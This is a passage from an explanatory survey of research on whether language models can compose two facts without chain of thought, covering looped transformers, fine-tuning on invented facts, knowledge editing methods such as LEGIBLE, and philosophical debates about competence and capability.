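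Without two-hop statements in its training data, a GPT-2 model answered up to 97% of single-fact questions but almost no two-hop questions. Karmim and colleagues tried nine ways of adding such statements or rewriting the facts. The best raised two-hop accuracy to 76% for exposed people who weren't in the fine-tuning questions. For unexposed people, accuracy stayed at 1–2% with all nine methods. Missing knowledge can't explain this, because in the best condition the model still answered 82% of the single-fact questions about unexposed people. Their friends also never appeared in a two-hop statement, so the second fact needed for each two-hop question was always isolated, and the four-question experiment predicts failure in that case.

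Statements that named the friend did not help on their own (2% accuracy), but statements that left the name out raised accuracy to 54% in English and 71% in a more formal notation. The model apparently needed examples that omitted the bridge entity to learn to answer without writing it. Even the 76% accuracy may not reflect composition, since pretraining included two-hop statements about these same people. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the model learned associations tied to particular people rather than a reusable rule.

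Allen-Zhu's much larger models had trained on at least a trillion tokens of real text, but they could barely join two facts stated in the prompt. They correctly answered at least 99% of the questions that required only one of the facts. Because the models did not have to recall anything, the test provides no evidence about copies of facts in upper layers. It suggests, however, that ordinary pretraining gives models little practice in two-hop reasoning. Allen-Zhu recommends adding reasoning examples early in pretraining, before the model has absorbed most of its knowledge.

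### Running the same layers twice

If the upper layers lack a fact that the lower layers hold, the model could run the lower layers again, as a looped transformer does. Looping resembles back-patching, except that every hidden state passes through the layers again and the model is trained with the loop.

Zhang and colleagues made the upper four layers of their model share parameters with the lower four. In this looped model, accuracy on questions with an isolated second fact rose from near zero to 97% when the first fact was combined, and to 84% when it was isolated. The model's hidden state for Tolva as a derived entity also resembled the one it forms when her name is in the input. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.81, compared with about zero in the ordinary model.

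Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, found that this ability develops in three stages. Their model first memorised its training examples, then learned to answer withheld chains of facts it had seen combined in other chains, and only much later learned to chain facts it had seen on their own. An ordinary 8-layer model with the same amount of computation never reached the third stage. The researchers also found that more loops at test time let a model answer longer chains than it had seen in training, but too many loops made its predictions worse.

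Looping does not always work. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoLoop*, used a harder test in which the isolated facts concerned 500 entities that never appeared in any two-hop example. Their looped model answered 71.1% of withheld chains of combined facts but only 8.3% of chains of isolated facts. For both kinds of chain, the logit lens gave the right bridge entity a probability of practically 1 after the first loop.

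The hidden state contained the bridge entity in a form that the second loop could not use well. Its cosine similarity to the entity's embedding was only about 0.3. Fu and colleagues therefore mixed that embedding into the hidden state between the two loops, without retraining the model:

$$h \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,\text{Norm}(e_b)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $e_b$ is the embedding of the entity that the lens ranked first, and Norm rescales it. Accuracy on isolated facts rose from 8.3% to 25.9% with $\alpha = 0.1$, and came close to 100% with $\alpha$ around 0.5. The second hop can thus fail even when the bridge entity is perfectly decodable and available in time, and the second fact is stored in the right layers. A new design, DiscoLoop, builds this mixing into the model. It learned two-hop reasoning faster, and did better than other looped models when trained on real text.

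The results for plain looped models look contradictory until we compare the training data:

| Study | Isolated facts | Two-hop examples per combined fact | Plain looped model on isolated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 5%, same entities as the combined facts | 7.2 | 84% |
| Kohli and colleagues | 5%, same entities as the combined facts | 7.2 | succeeds after long training |
| Fu and colleagues | 50%, separate entities | 2 | 8.3% |

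Looping seems to work when training includes many examples of composing facts and the isolated facts involve entities that also appear in chains.

Wang, Kohli, Fu and their colleagues trained their models to predict only the final answer, whereas language models learn to predict every token. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) compared the two methods using the facts from Fu and colleagues' test, which they turned into short sentences such as "Mira's mother's employer is Brask". With either method, plain looped models, ordinary transformers and DiscoLoop correctly answered at most 1.2% of questions about isolated facts.

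Zhang and Chen therefore designed Baton, a family of looped models that passes the bridge entity to the second loop as an embedding. When trained only on answers, the two best versions peaked at 98–100% on isolated facts and stayed at 96% or above. One of them never succeeded when it was trained on every token. This is because the next word after "Mira's mother's" is a relation, such as "employer", and training on every token pushes the model to predict that relation at the position where this version needs to work out "Tolva".

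The other version computes the bridge entity in a separate set of hidden states that don't predict a word. Its accuracy on isolated facts peaked at 78% on average, but every run ended below its own peak, at between 14% and 86%. Zhang and Chen traced the decline to the second hop, since the model still recalled both single facts. Adjusting the training targets to remove the influence of accidental word frequencies in the training set raised the average peak to 93% but did not prevent the decline. Both versions also declined when trained only on answers if they used rotary position encoding, a common way of representing word order in current language models, so predicting every token isn't the only cause of the decline.

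### From small models to large ones

In Llama 2, Yang and colleagues found stronger evidence of the first hop than of the second. Wang and colleagues suggest that the circuit in their small models could explain this, because every individual fact trains the first hop but only facts used in chains train the second. The circuit could also explain why models do better with countries than with years as bridge entities, if training text more often describes a country without naming it and then states a fact about it. Nobody has yet counted such sentences in the training text of a large model.

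Large models probably don't train under the conditions that produce grokking in these small models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that grokking needs at least about 5.4 two-hop examples per single fact, and they cite an estimate of 0.5 for 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions based on real facts. To test their looped model on real facts from Wikidata, they had to select an unusually dense group of entities. The model answered 66% of questions that combined two isolated facts. Most rare facts also appear only a few times in a large model's training, whereas these small models are trained on their whole training set hundreds or thousands of times.

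The small models' complete failure on isolated facts may not carry over either. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions that join facts few texts would combine. This is consistent with the results from the small models, which also answer new pairings as long as the second fact has appeared in some other chain. The fact that Roger Martin du Gard won the 1937 Nobel Prize in Literature could easily have appeared in one, for instance in a text that identifies the year by another event.

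Real text also presents the same fact in many wordings and positions, which may have some of the same effect as Venuto and Venuto's second format. If the deeper routes to single facts that Hochman and colleagues found also work for a derived bridge entity, a large model may have a usable copy of a fact in its later layers even if that fact never appeared in a chain during training.

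## New facts added by fine-tuning

The small models trained from scratch had never learned ordinary language, so they may compose facts differently from large language models. Researchers can avoid this problem by using fine-tuning, a short period of further training, to teach invented facts to a pretrained model. They control how the model learns each fact, and because the facts are invented, the pretraining text can't contain a shortcut to the answer.

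### Two invented facts

In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) wrote 693 pairs of facts about fictional people, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The two-hop question for this pair asks which city Russ's spouse was born in. Hay is the bridge entity, and the answer is Showing.

For 450 of the pairs, the training data contained the two single facts and two versions of the two-hop question, one with an immediate answer and one with the intermediate step written out. These questions gave the models practice in combining facts. For the other 243 pairs, the models saw only the single facts, in separate documents, and the researchers used the two-hop questions only for testing. With 30 wordings of each item, there were 68,580 training examples.

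The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. All four learned the single facts and did well on the test questions with chain of thought. Without chain of thought, every model scored at chance, and Llama 3 got 0%. GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o mini even with chain of thought. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service caused this, so the GPT-4o result is weaker evidence about large models.

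Accuracy can hide partial progress, because a model might make "Showing" more likely without ranking it first. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers therefore also measured the loss on the right answer:

$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\text{Showing} \mid \text{question})$$

The researchers compared the loss on the correct answer with the loss on cities taken at random from other test questions. The loss on the correct answer would have been lower if the models had got any closer to it, but the two losses were nearly identical throughout training. Changing the training mix did not help either. Llama did worse with chain of thought when the researchers left out the examples with written-out reasoning or all the two-hop examples, and without chain of thought it stayed at chance with every mix.

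They then tried two ways to help the model. First, they trained only the early layers on facts like Russ's marriage and only later layers on facts like Hay's birthplace, so that the facts would be stored in the order the model needs them. They reasoned that ordinary fine-tuning should put about half of the pairs in the right order by chance, so it should score around 50% if storage order were the only obstacle. Forcing the order lowered the loss slightly, but it stayed close to chance. Second, they added a training term that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity at layer 10. Llama learned to do this for the training questions but not for the test questions, so here even the first hop did not carry over to new pairs.

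The small models trained from scratch would probably fail this test too. Both facts in each test pair are isolated, and those models could not use an isolated fact as a second hop. They also needed several two-hop examples per fact and very long training, whereas the fine-tuned models got one two-hop question per training pair and a single pass through the data. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that this training may have put too little pressure on the models to learn to compose facts.

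### Facts learned together

Llama scored above zero without chain of thought in two easier conditions. In one, the two facts of each pair always appeared in the same training document. In the other, the researchers did no fine-tuning and put both facts in the prompt, mixed with facts about ten other couples.

Success with both facts in the prompt or in one training document does not show that a model can recall two facts in sequence. In the prompt, attention can reach both sentences directly. In a shared training document, the model repeatedly has to predict "Showing" after text that mentions Russ, so it can learn a direct link between the two names. Putting details about the couple's height and hobbies between the two facts had little effect on accuracy, but including facts about other couples lowered it, and with ten other couples it fell to chance.

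A reader of the researchers' online post suggested that the model might simply be associating each name with the cities in its document. Balesni and colleagues called this a fair point and sympathized with the view that success in this set-up "probably doesn't count as true reasoning". A commenter later reported a test with three other couples per document. One run gave about 25% accuracy, compared with about 5% in the paper. The commenter saw this as a sign of real composition, and the researchers replied that results vary a lot between runs. Picking one of the document's four cities at random would also be right 25% of the time.

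### From a general failure to a mixed picture

The "two-hop curse" is the complete failure on two-hop questions about facts learned in separate documents. The name echoes the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" cannot answer when given B and asked for A. In the November 2024 version of the paper, Balesni and colleagues concluded that language models lack a general ability to reason latently over several hops.

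They supported this conclusion by testing nine models on Biran and colleagues' questions about real facts. Without chain of thought, Llama 3.1 405B got every question wrong in about half of the categories, and the other models did so in most. The researchers suggested that the successes came from facts that had appeared together in pretraining. But success in only some categories could also mean that models compose certain facts and not others. The general claim therefore depended mainly on the results for invented facts.

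The following month, *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) reported a different result. Each question combined a new fact with one the model already knew. In some questions, the new fact was the first hop. For example, after learning that John Doe lives in Tokyo, the model had to say which language people in his city speak. In others, the new fact was the second hop. After learning that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe, the model had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensō-ji temple.

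As OLMo 7B learned the single facts, the right answers to both kinds of question rose in its ranking of the possible answers. Ranking is a more lenient measure than accuracy, and the effect often appeared only at certain learning rates. When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned only the early layers, so that the new fact was stored there, the model could use it as the first hop but not as the second. When they fine-tuned only the late layers, the model could use it as the second hop but not as the first. We would expect this if the model recalls the two facts one after the other.

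They also studied how a model learns to draw such conclusions. They trained models further on a mixture of facts and their implications, then tested them on new facts. The models failed if every implication had come before the fact it depends on in training. A model may therefore learn to compose a type of fact by training on consequences of facts it already knows.

Balesni and colleagues adopted this design when they revised their paper as *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They wrote 17 sets of about 20 facts, each linking a fictional person to a real entity, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". Llama 3 8B then had to combine these with facts it had already learned, for example that Martin Odersky created Scala, to name the creator of Nadia's favorite language. It recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the existing ones, and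 correctly answered about 20% of the two-hop questions without chain of thought.

| First fact | Second fact | Result without chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, separate document | chance |
| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, same document | above chance, possibly through a direct link |
| Prompt | Prompt | above chance |
| Fine-tuning | Pretraining | about 20% |

The result in the last row changed the paper's conclusion. No text links the fictional Nadia to Odersky, so the model cannot have memorised the answer. The earlier failures still stood, and the revised paper refers to them when it warns about spurious failures. In the discussion of their post, the researchers wrote that they had expected something like the reversal curse. They had no good explanation for why one natural fact makes such a difference, and they agreed that latent two-hop reasoning is unreliable.

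Some of the 20% comes from guessing. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, reran the test with 18 sets and 1,380 questions. Llama 3 8B answered 8% correctly before learning anything about the fictional people and 17% afterwards. Qwen2.5 7B rose only from 9% to 11%. There is good evidence that Llama composes some of these facts, but the effect is small, and it is nearly absent in Qwen.

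The fact about Scala's creator may have appeared in other chains during pretraining. This would fit Zhang and colleagues' small models, which could chain an isolated first fact with a second fact that they had already seen in a chain. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* supports the related idea that a model must learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions latently, but not to answer them with chain of thought. Feng and colleagues' question about the mayor is harder to explain this way, because its second fact was new and had never appeared in a chain. Fine-tuning all the layers of a pretrained model may put a copy of a new fact in the late layers without any two-hop examples.

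### Editing a fact the model already knows

Researchers can also use knowledge editing to change a fact the model already knows, then check whether its consequences change too. In one example, researchers train the model to state that the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia. The model should then give Latvian as the official language of her country. Editing is a good test of composition because any shortcut from pretraining would favour the old answer, Russian.

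Shi used edits of this kind from MQuAKE and separated two-hop questions by which hop the edit changes. If the edit changes the second hop, the answer is the word the model was fine-tuned to output. After plain fine-tuning, the model answers 81–89% of these questions correctly, but it may just be repeating that word. If the edit changes only the first hop, as in the Lipnitskaya example, the answer is something the model had already learned about the new bridge entity before the edit. Shi's main results come from 213 questions of this kind.

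After plain fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B each scored 30% on these questions. The models recalled the edited fact at least 97% of the time and had already learned 86–91% of the second facts. Many of their wrong answers were the bridge entity, as with Yavuz's small models. For example, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 gave "Latvia" as the official language of Lipnitskaya's country.

As a possible remedy, the editing method CaKE adds practice reasoning questions about each new fact, written by another language model, but it scored 27–34%, no better than plain fine-tuning. AlphaEdit, which writes the new fact into early MLP layers and adds no practice questions, scored 53% on Qwen2.5. But it scored only 2–12% across the three models when the edited fact was the second hop, which is consistent with Feng and colleagues' finding about early layers.

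Shi argues that the models' reasoning is intact and that fine-tuning stores the new fact in the wrong form. The model learns to output "Latvia" when asked for Lipnitskaya's citizenship. But when it processes "the country where Yulia Lipnitskaya holds citizenship", it doesn't form the representation of Latvia required for the second hop.

### Where the second hop needs its bridge entity

To find which layers the second hop depends on, Shi inserted the bridge entity into unedited models. The prompt described the entity without naming it, as in "the country of citizenship of" a person. At the last token of the description, Shi replaced the hidden state after one layer with the state the same model produces for the entity's name in a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Russia".

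| Model | No insertion | Best insertion | Layers where insertion works | Entity named in the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6% | 20% | 2–10 | 34% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3% | 26% | 0–10 | 33% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4% | 20% | 6–12 | 22% |

All of these scores are low because Shi did not check whether the models knew the second fact. Accuracy when the entity is named is a better guide to what was achievable, and the best insertions reached about 60–90% of that level. Insertion at late layers did not help. A separate test with an invented relation in Qwen3 4B showed the same pattern more clearly. Insertion at layers 8 to 16 raised accuracy from 10% to 80%, but with insertion from layer 24 onwards, accuracy never exceeded 17%. This supports the late-arrival explanation that Biran and colleagues proposed for unedited models.

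A second test measured how long the model keeps using the bridge entity. Shi took questions that the unedited models answered correctly and blocked later tokens from attending to the end of the description from a chosen layer onwards. In Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, 86% of the answers remained correct when the block began at layer 22, and 99% when it began at layer 24. The model therefore seems to use the bridge entity until about layer 24, although the entity must be in place much earlier. But blocking from the early layers removed only 40–48% of the correct answers in the three models. The models must have reached the rest another way, perhaps through a shortcut or information carried by other tokens.

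Shi then looked at this position in the edited models. Before the edit, Qwen2.5's hidden state at layer 24 was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23% of questions. After plain fine-tuning, this rose to only 38%. So for most questions, the state was still closer to the old entity (such as Russia), even though the model had learned to output the new one (Latvia). The measure is rough, since the state was sometimes closer to the new entity even before the model was trained on the new fact.

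Patching gives stronger evidence because it changes the model's answers. Shi replaced the hidden state at this position with the unedited model's representation of the new entity. On Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from 21–28% to 54–55%, depending on the editing method. It also rose to 35–45% on Llama 3 and 45–51% on Qwen3. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20% accuracy, so the gain did not come from disturbing the computation. Biran and colleagues' back-patching results lacked a control like this. However, the patch supplies the result of the first hop, so the gain shows only that the second hop still works.

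### Training the bridge entity into place

Shi's training method, LEGIBLE, teaches the model to form this representation itself. It adds two terms to the ordinary language-modelling loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(d) - e_t \rVert^2}{\lVert e_t \rVert^2}$$

The first term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$, trains the model to state the new fact. In $\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}}$, $d$ is a description such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya", and $h_t(d)$ is the hidden state at its last token after layer $t$. The target $e_t$ is the unedited model's hidden state at the same layer for "Latvia" in a neutral sentence. If the target were (3, 4) and the hidden state (3, 1), the squared distance would be 9 and the squared length of the target 25, so the term would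 be 9/25 = 0.36. The term is zero when the two states match.

The last term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$, uses the same kind of distance to keep three other people's countries unchanged, so that the model does not give Latvia as everyone's country. Shi set the weight $w$ to 3 and $t$ to the layer where the model stops using the bridge entity, layer 24 in Qwen2.5 7B. The training data contains no two-hop questions.

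| Model | Original facts, before editing | Plain fine-tuning | CaKE | LEGIBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% | 30% | 27% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 30% | 34% | 62% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52% | 30% | 31% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 61% | 38% | 42% | 78% |

The first column gives each model's score on the same 213 chains with their true facts. With LEGIBLE, all four models composed the edited facts more often than the original ones. The scoring is generous because an answer counts if the right name appears anywhere in a short output, in either of two forms of the question. Under a stricter rule that rejects answers naming the bridge entity or the old answer, Qwen2.5 7B scored 50% with LEGIBLE, 35% on the original facts and 15% with plain fine-tuning.

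The result depends on the choice of target. When Shi kept everything else the same but pulled the hidden state towards the vector that makes the model output "Latvia", accuracy was only 22–23% on the three smaller models. Pulling it towards the token's input embedding gave 25–27%. Balesni and colleagues had used similar targets when they rewarded Llama for representing the bridge entity, which may be one reason that attempt failed.

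An edited fact competes with the old one, which could explain some of the failures of plain fine-tuning. But LEGIBLE also helped on Balesni and colleagues' questions about fictional people and real entities, where there is no old fact. With LEGIBLE, Llama 3 8B answered 49% of them correctly, compared with 17% after plain fine-tuning and 67% when the question named the real entity. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 41%, 11% and 66%.

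### How far the repair extends

A model that composes only about half of its own facts is an easy baseline to beat, so Shi also tested whether those facts are stored in the wrong form. Shi used LEGIBLE to train Qwen2.5 7B again on the true first facts of the 213 chains, which it already knew. Accuracy on the chains rose from 54% to 67%, while plain fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 46%. On questions with other second hops, where the model knew both single facts, LEGIBLE raised accuracy from 75% to 89%.

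The form in which a model learned the first fact can therefore limit composition even when the fact comes from pretraining. But after Shi rewrote 120 facts of one relation, accuracy on other facts of that relation rose only from 54% to 56%. Similarly, Balesni and colleagues' Llama learned to represent only the bridge entities it had practised. These results support parts of two readings. The second hop often works once it receives a suitable bridge entity, as the limited-execution reading predicts, but whether it receives one depends on how the model learned the first fact.

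Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, found a related difference between facts in eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on arbitrary labels based on a known fact, such as "crab" for places in Europe and "zebra" for places in Asia, without stating the rule. A model that had learned "crab" for Paris should then also give "crab" for Munich. Across 70 relations, success correlated strongly (0.87 to 0.92) with how well a linear probe could read the original fact, here the continent, from the hidden state at the place's name before fine-tuning, and less strongly with the model's ability to recall the fact. This also shows that a model may be able to state a fact without being able to build on it, although it is not a two-hop test, since a model can learn to go straight from the hidden state to the label.

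The experiments don't fully support Shi's claim that reasoning is intact. LEGIBLE trains the model to complete the first hop inside a description, which is part of answering a two-hop question. About a quarter of the test questions contain a description from training word for word, although Qwen2.5 did almost as well on the rest (69%, against 75% on that quarter). The method also damages other knowledge. After an edit, Qwen2.5 7B kept 66% of the facts it had known about other subjects of the same relation, and Llama 3 kept 46%. Plain fine-tuning did more damage, with the models keeping 42% and 26%.

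The largest model in these tests has 14 billion parameters and is far weaker than the recent models that Greenblatt tested. Shi also uses real bridge entities that the models know well. Nobody has yet shown that LEGIBLE would help with the question about Russ's spouse, where the model learns about Hay only through fine-tuning. The second fact in that question is also new, and the small models failed in that case. Inserting the fine-tuned model's own representation of Hay into the question would show whether the second hop works when the first has succeeded.

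## When internal evidence counts as evidence of an ability

Back-patching corrected many of the two-hop failures that Biran and colleagues tested, and Shi's patches also corrected wrong answers. The models may have been able to compose these facts all along, or the experimenters may have given them an ability they lacked. To decide, we need a criterion for having an ability, and philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree on one.

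### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" but knows how to conjugate "swim". Most listeners also lose track of a sentence with several nested clauses because their memory is limited, even though they know the grammar. In contrast, someone who speaks only English fails to understand Mandarin because they don't know the language.

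Psychologists try to tell a hidden ability from a missing one by removing an obstacle and testing again. Babies have poor motor control, so they drop their toys even though they know something about gravity. This knowledge shows when they only have to look, because they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone considers this failure better evidence of a missing ability, because it persisted after the researchers had removed the obvious obstacle.

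Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers rarely give language models the benefit of the doubt they give humans. The paper defines competence as the computational capacity to succeed at a task under ideal conditions, but a model's performance can depend on how it is tested. For example, researchers can ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English, or they can compare the probabilities it gives the two sentences. Models often do better on the second test, which doesn't require an explicit judgement about grammar. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that the gap between demanding and undemanding tests is largest for models with few parameters and little training data.

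Balesni and colleagues compared losses, which is an easy test of this kind. Llama and Qwen still showed no progress on questions like the one about Russ's spouse, so their failure, like Nim's, persisted on an easier test.

### The case for a hidden ability

Suppose a model can name the performer of *Imagine* and the spouse of John Lennon, but not the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*. Its hidden states represent Lennon, and it completes the second hop if that representation forms early enough. It also answers correctly after rerunning a few of its layers or processing some filler tokens. None of these changes adds information about whom Lennon married. It therefore seems that the model could already combine the two facts and that something else prevented it from doing so.

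Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) reason similarly about people in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. People can often understand or produce more sentences when they have extra time or pencil and paper. Fodor and Pylyshyn think these aids affect memory and attention, not knowledge of the language.

Millière and Rathkopf describe two obstacles that could hide an ability in a language model. The first is limited computation. They cite Huginn, an experimental looped model that can run for a varying number of passes. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone making lamps from glow sticks, who "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few passes it ranked "jars" above the right answer, "glow sticks", but after more passes it ranked "glow sticks" higher. The second obstacle is interference between mechanisms. Small transformers trained on a type of arithmetic can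 learn a general method and still make mistakes, because memorised answers compete with it until further training removes them.

### The case against

On the opposing view, a system has an ability only if it succeeds under ordinary conditions. Someone who can multiply 47 by 86 only on paper knows how to multiply but can't do that calculation mentally. Latent two-hop reasoning, like mental arithmetic, is done without writing out the steps, so success with a written chain of thought is no evidence for it. On this view, success after rerunning layers 9 to 15 of Llama 2 doesn't count either, because no one runs the model that way in ordinary use. Unlike Huginn, Llama 2 wasn't trained to repeat its layers.

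Fodor and Pylyshyn also give a reason to doubt the comparison with pencil and paper. A Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, can use more tape without changing its program, but adding units to a neural network changes the connections that determine what it computes. Filler tokens are more like extra tape, because the same layers process a longer input. Back-patching is harder to classify because it adds no units but sends a hidden state through the layers in an order the model never used in training. Since a transformer stores its facts in its layers, this order also changes which facts it can look up at each step.

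Even Millière and Rathkopf's argument does not justify discounting every failure. They treat a cause of failure as separate from the ability only if it lies in parts of the model that don't contribute to its successes. When asked for the spouse of Mozart's mother, Llama 2 7B answered "Maria" instead of "Leopold". Information about Maria had raised the probability of both names. The same process therefore seems to help produce both the right answer and the wrong one, so it is hard to dismiss the failure as interference separate from the ability.

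An experimenter can also carry out part of the task for the model. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which concerns models that process images as well as text, offers a way to keep track of this:

$$\text{Cap}(X; a) = P(X = 1 \mid do(A = a))$$

Here $X = 1$ means the model succeeds at a step, and $A$ is the state of that step's prerequisites. The model's success rate is its natural capability when researchers leave the prerequisites alone, and its intrinsic capability when researchers supply them correctly. Researchers can also corrupt the prerequisites.

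The bridge entity is the prerequisite for the second hop. Shi's insertions therefore measured the model's intrinsic capability at that step, not its ability to answer the whole question unaided.

### Who chooses the layers

Back-patching avoids this objection, because the experimenter doesn't need to know the bridge entity. What the experimenter supplies is the choice of layers. Because a repair by any pair of layers counted, the successful pair could differ from question to question. Let $s(q,b)$ be 1 if the model answers question $q$ correctly with patch $b$, and 0 otherwise. For $N$ questions, Biran and colleagues' repair rate and the success rate of the best single patch are

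$$\text{repair rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_q \max_b s(q,b), \qquad \text{best single patch} = \max_b \frac{1}{N}\sum_q s(q,b)$$

Suppose three possible patches are tried on three failed questions, and each patch repairs a different question. The repair rate is 100%, but each patch repairs only a third of the questions.

The same difference matters under the definition in *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), which calls an ability latent if prompting or steering the model's internal states can bring it out, and absent if the model needs further training. The behaviour must also be consistent across similar questions and prompts. A back-patch could therefore reveal a latent ability if the same pair of layers worked for most questions. Biran and colleagues say their method could become practical if researchers could choose the layers in advance. Jan and colleagues found only a small gain with a fixed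 pair, so by this standard the evidence for a latent ability is much weaker than the repair rates suggest.

### What counts as trying

Harding and Sharadin propose in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. These conditions include the prompt and the method of choosing output tokens. "Reliably" excludes luck. A program that outputs random tokens could produce any correct answer once, but we wouldn't say it can answer questions. The definition also requires one set of conditions to work across many questions, which matters for back-patching.

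The requirement that a model try to do the task rules out answers that are correct by coincidence. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34, the correct answer isn't evidence that it can add. Harding and Sharadin say a model tries to do a task if that task best explains its output, a definition that doesn't assume models have intentions. They suggest testing this by changing the input. If the model is trying to add, its output should change when the numbers change but stay the same when only the wording does.

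This notion of trying doesn't require deliberation, so it can apply to a model that has to answer immediately. Suppose a model is asked for the spouse of the performer of *Imagine* and answers "John Lennon". If it gives the same answer when asked for the performer's birthplace, its answers don't depend on the second relation and are better explained as attempts at the first hop alone. If it instead wrongly names Linda McCartney as the spouse but gives "Liverpool" as the birthplace, the wrong answer looks more like a failed attempt at the whole question.

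On two-hop questions, the test may discard the failures that matter most. Models often give the bridge entity as their answer, and if researchers exclude all these answers as non-attempts, a model could score highly on the few questions that remain. Harding and Sharadin recognise this danger and advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions.

The second weakness is that a model can pass by memorising a link from *Imagine* to Yoko Ono, because its answer still changes with the song and the relation but not with the wording. To rule out such a link, researchers need questions that the model can't have memorised, as in SOCRATES, or evidence from inside the model. Harding and Sharadin suggest looking for internal signs of trying. One possible sign is that swapping the bridge entity changes the output in the expected way, and researchers could also check for this when the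 model answers incorrectly.

The distinction between trying and succeeding also helps explain why prompts matter. According to Harding and Sharadin, solved examples help a model attempt the right task, whereas chain of thought makes an attempt more likely to succeed. The short instruction that Khandelwal and Pavlick added to their prompts probably helped models attempt the right task. Filler tokens seem to make an attempt more likely to succeed, since Greenblatt found that explaining their purpose to the model made almost no difference.

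Harding and Sharadin's account treats chain of thought as a background condition, so a model that succeeds with it can answer two-hop questions. To test latent reasoning, researchers have to define the task as answering without written steps. Harding and Sharadin also allow success to depend on internal states, so the task could require the model to use the bridge entity.

Back-patching fits less easily with Harding and Sharadin's account, which identifies a model with its parameters and architecture and treats prompts as external. A patch changes the computation between input and output, so the patched system is arguably a different model with the same parameters. Fine-tuning certainly creates a new model on this account, but Harding and Sharadin accept it as indirect evidence about the old model if very little training is enough.

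They also distinguish a general ability from an ability in a particular deployment. A model behind a perfect filter for harmful text could still produce such text in general, but not in that deployment. Similarly, a model might be able to compose two facts with filler tokens but not in a product that requires an immediate answer.

### Composing some facts but not others

Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that people who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John", a property they called systematicity. Someone who had memorised an enormous phrase book might know one sentence without the other, but native speakers don't have such gaps. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that this is because thoughts, like sentences, consist of parts that a mind can recombine. They expected inference to be systematic too, so that a mind that can infer P from "P and Q and R" should also be able to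 infer P from "P and Q".

Applied to two-hop questions, the argument is that a model with a general rule for combining facts should be able to apply it to any two facts it has learned. If the model fails because it hasn't learned one of the facts, the failure isn't evidence that it lacks the rule. Fodor and Pylyshyn make a similar exception for vocabulary, since a person can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer".

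The small transformer that Zhang and colleagues trained clearly lacked a fully general rule. It could answer who employed Mira's mother but not where her mother was born, although it had learned every fact needed for both answers. Fodor and Pylyshyn allow that a mind may fail on a more complex inference of the same type, but these two questions have the same length and the same first hop. Still, the model had done more than memorize answers to whole questions, because it could combine the fact about Tolva's employer with first-hop facts it had never seen in a chain.

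Uneven success across question types is harder to interpret in a large language model. The difference between country and year questions is evidence against a general rule only if the model retrieves both kinds of bridge entity equally early and equally well. Otherwise, a model that applies the same rule to both could still fail on year questions because too few layers remain after it retrieves the year.

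*Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) emphasises that Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim is about representations as well as behaviour. A part of a representation should contribute roughly the same thing wherever it occurs. In Zhang and colleagues' ordinary transformer, the hidden state for Tolva when the model derived her had almost nothing in common with the hidden state for her name in the input. By contrast, replacing France with China inside Claude worked for several different questions, as we would expect from a reusable part.

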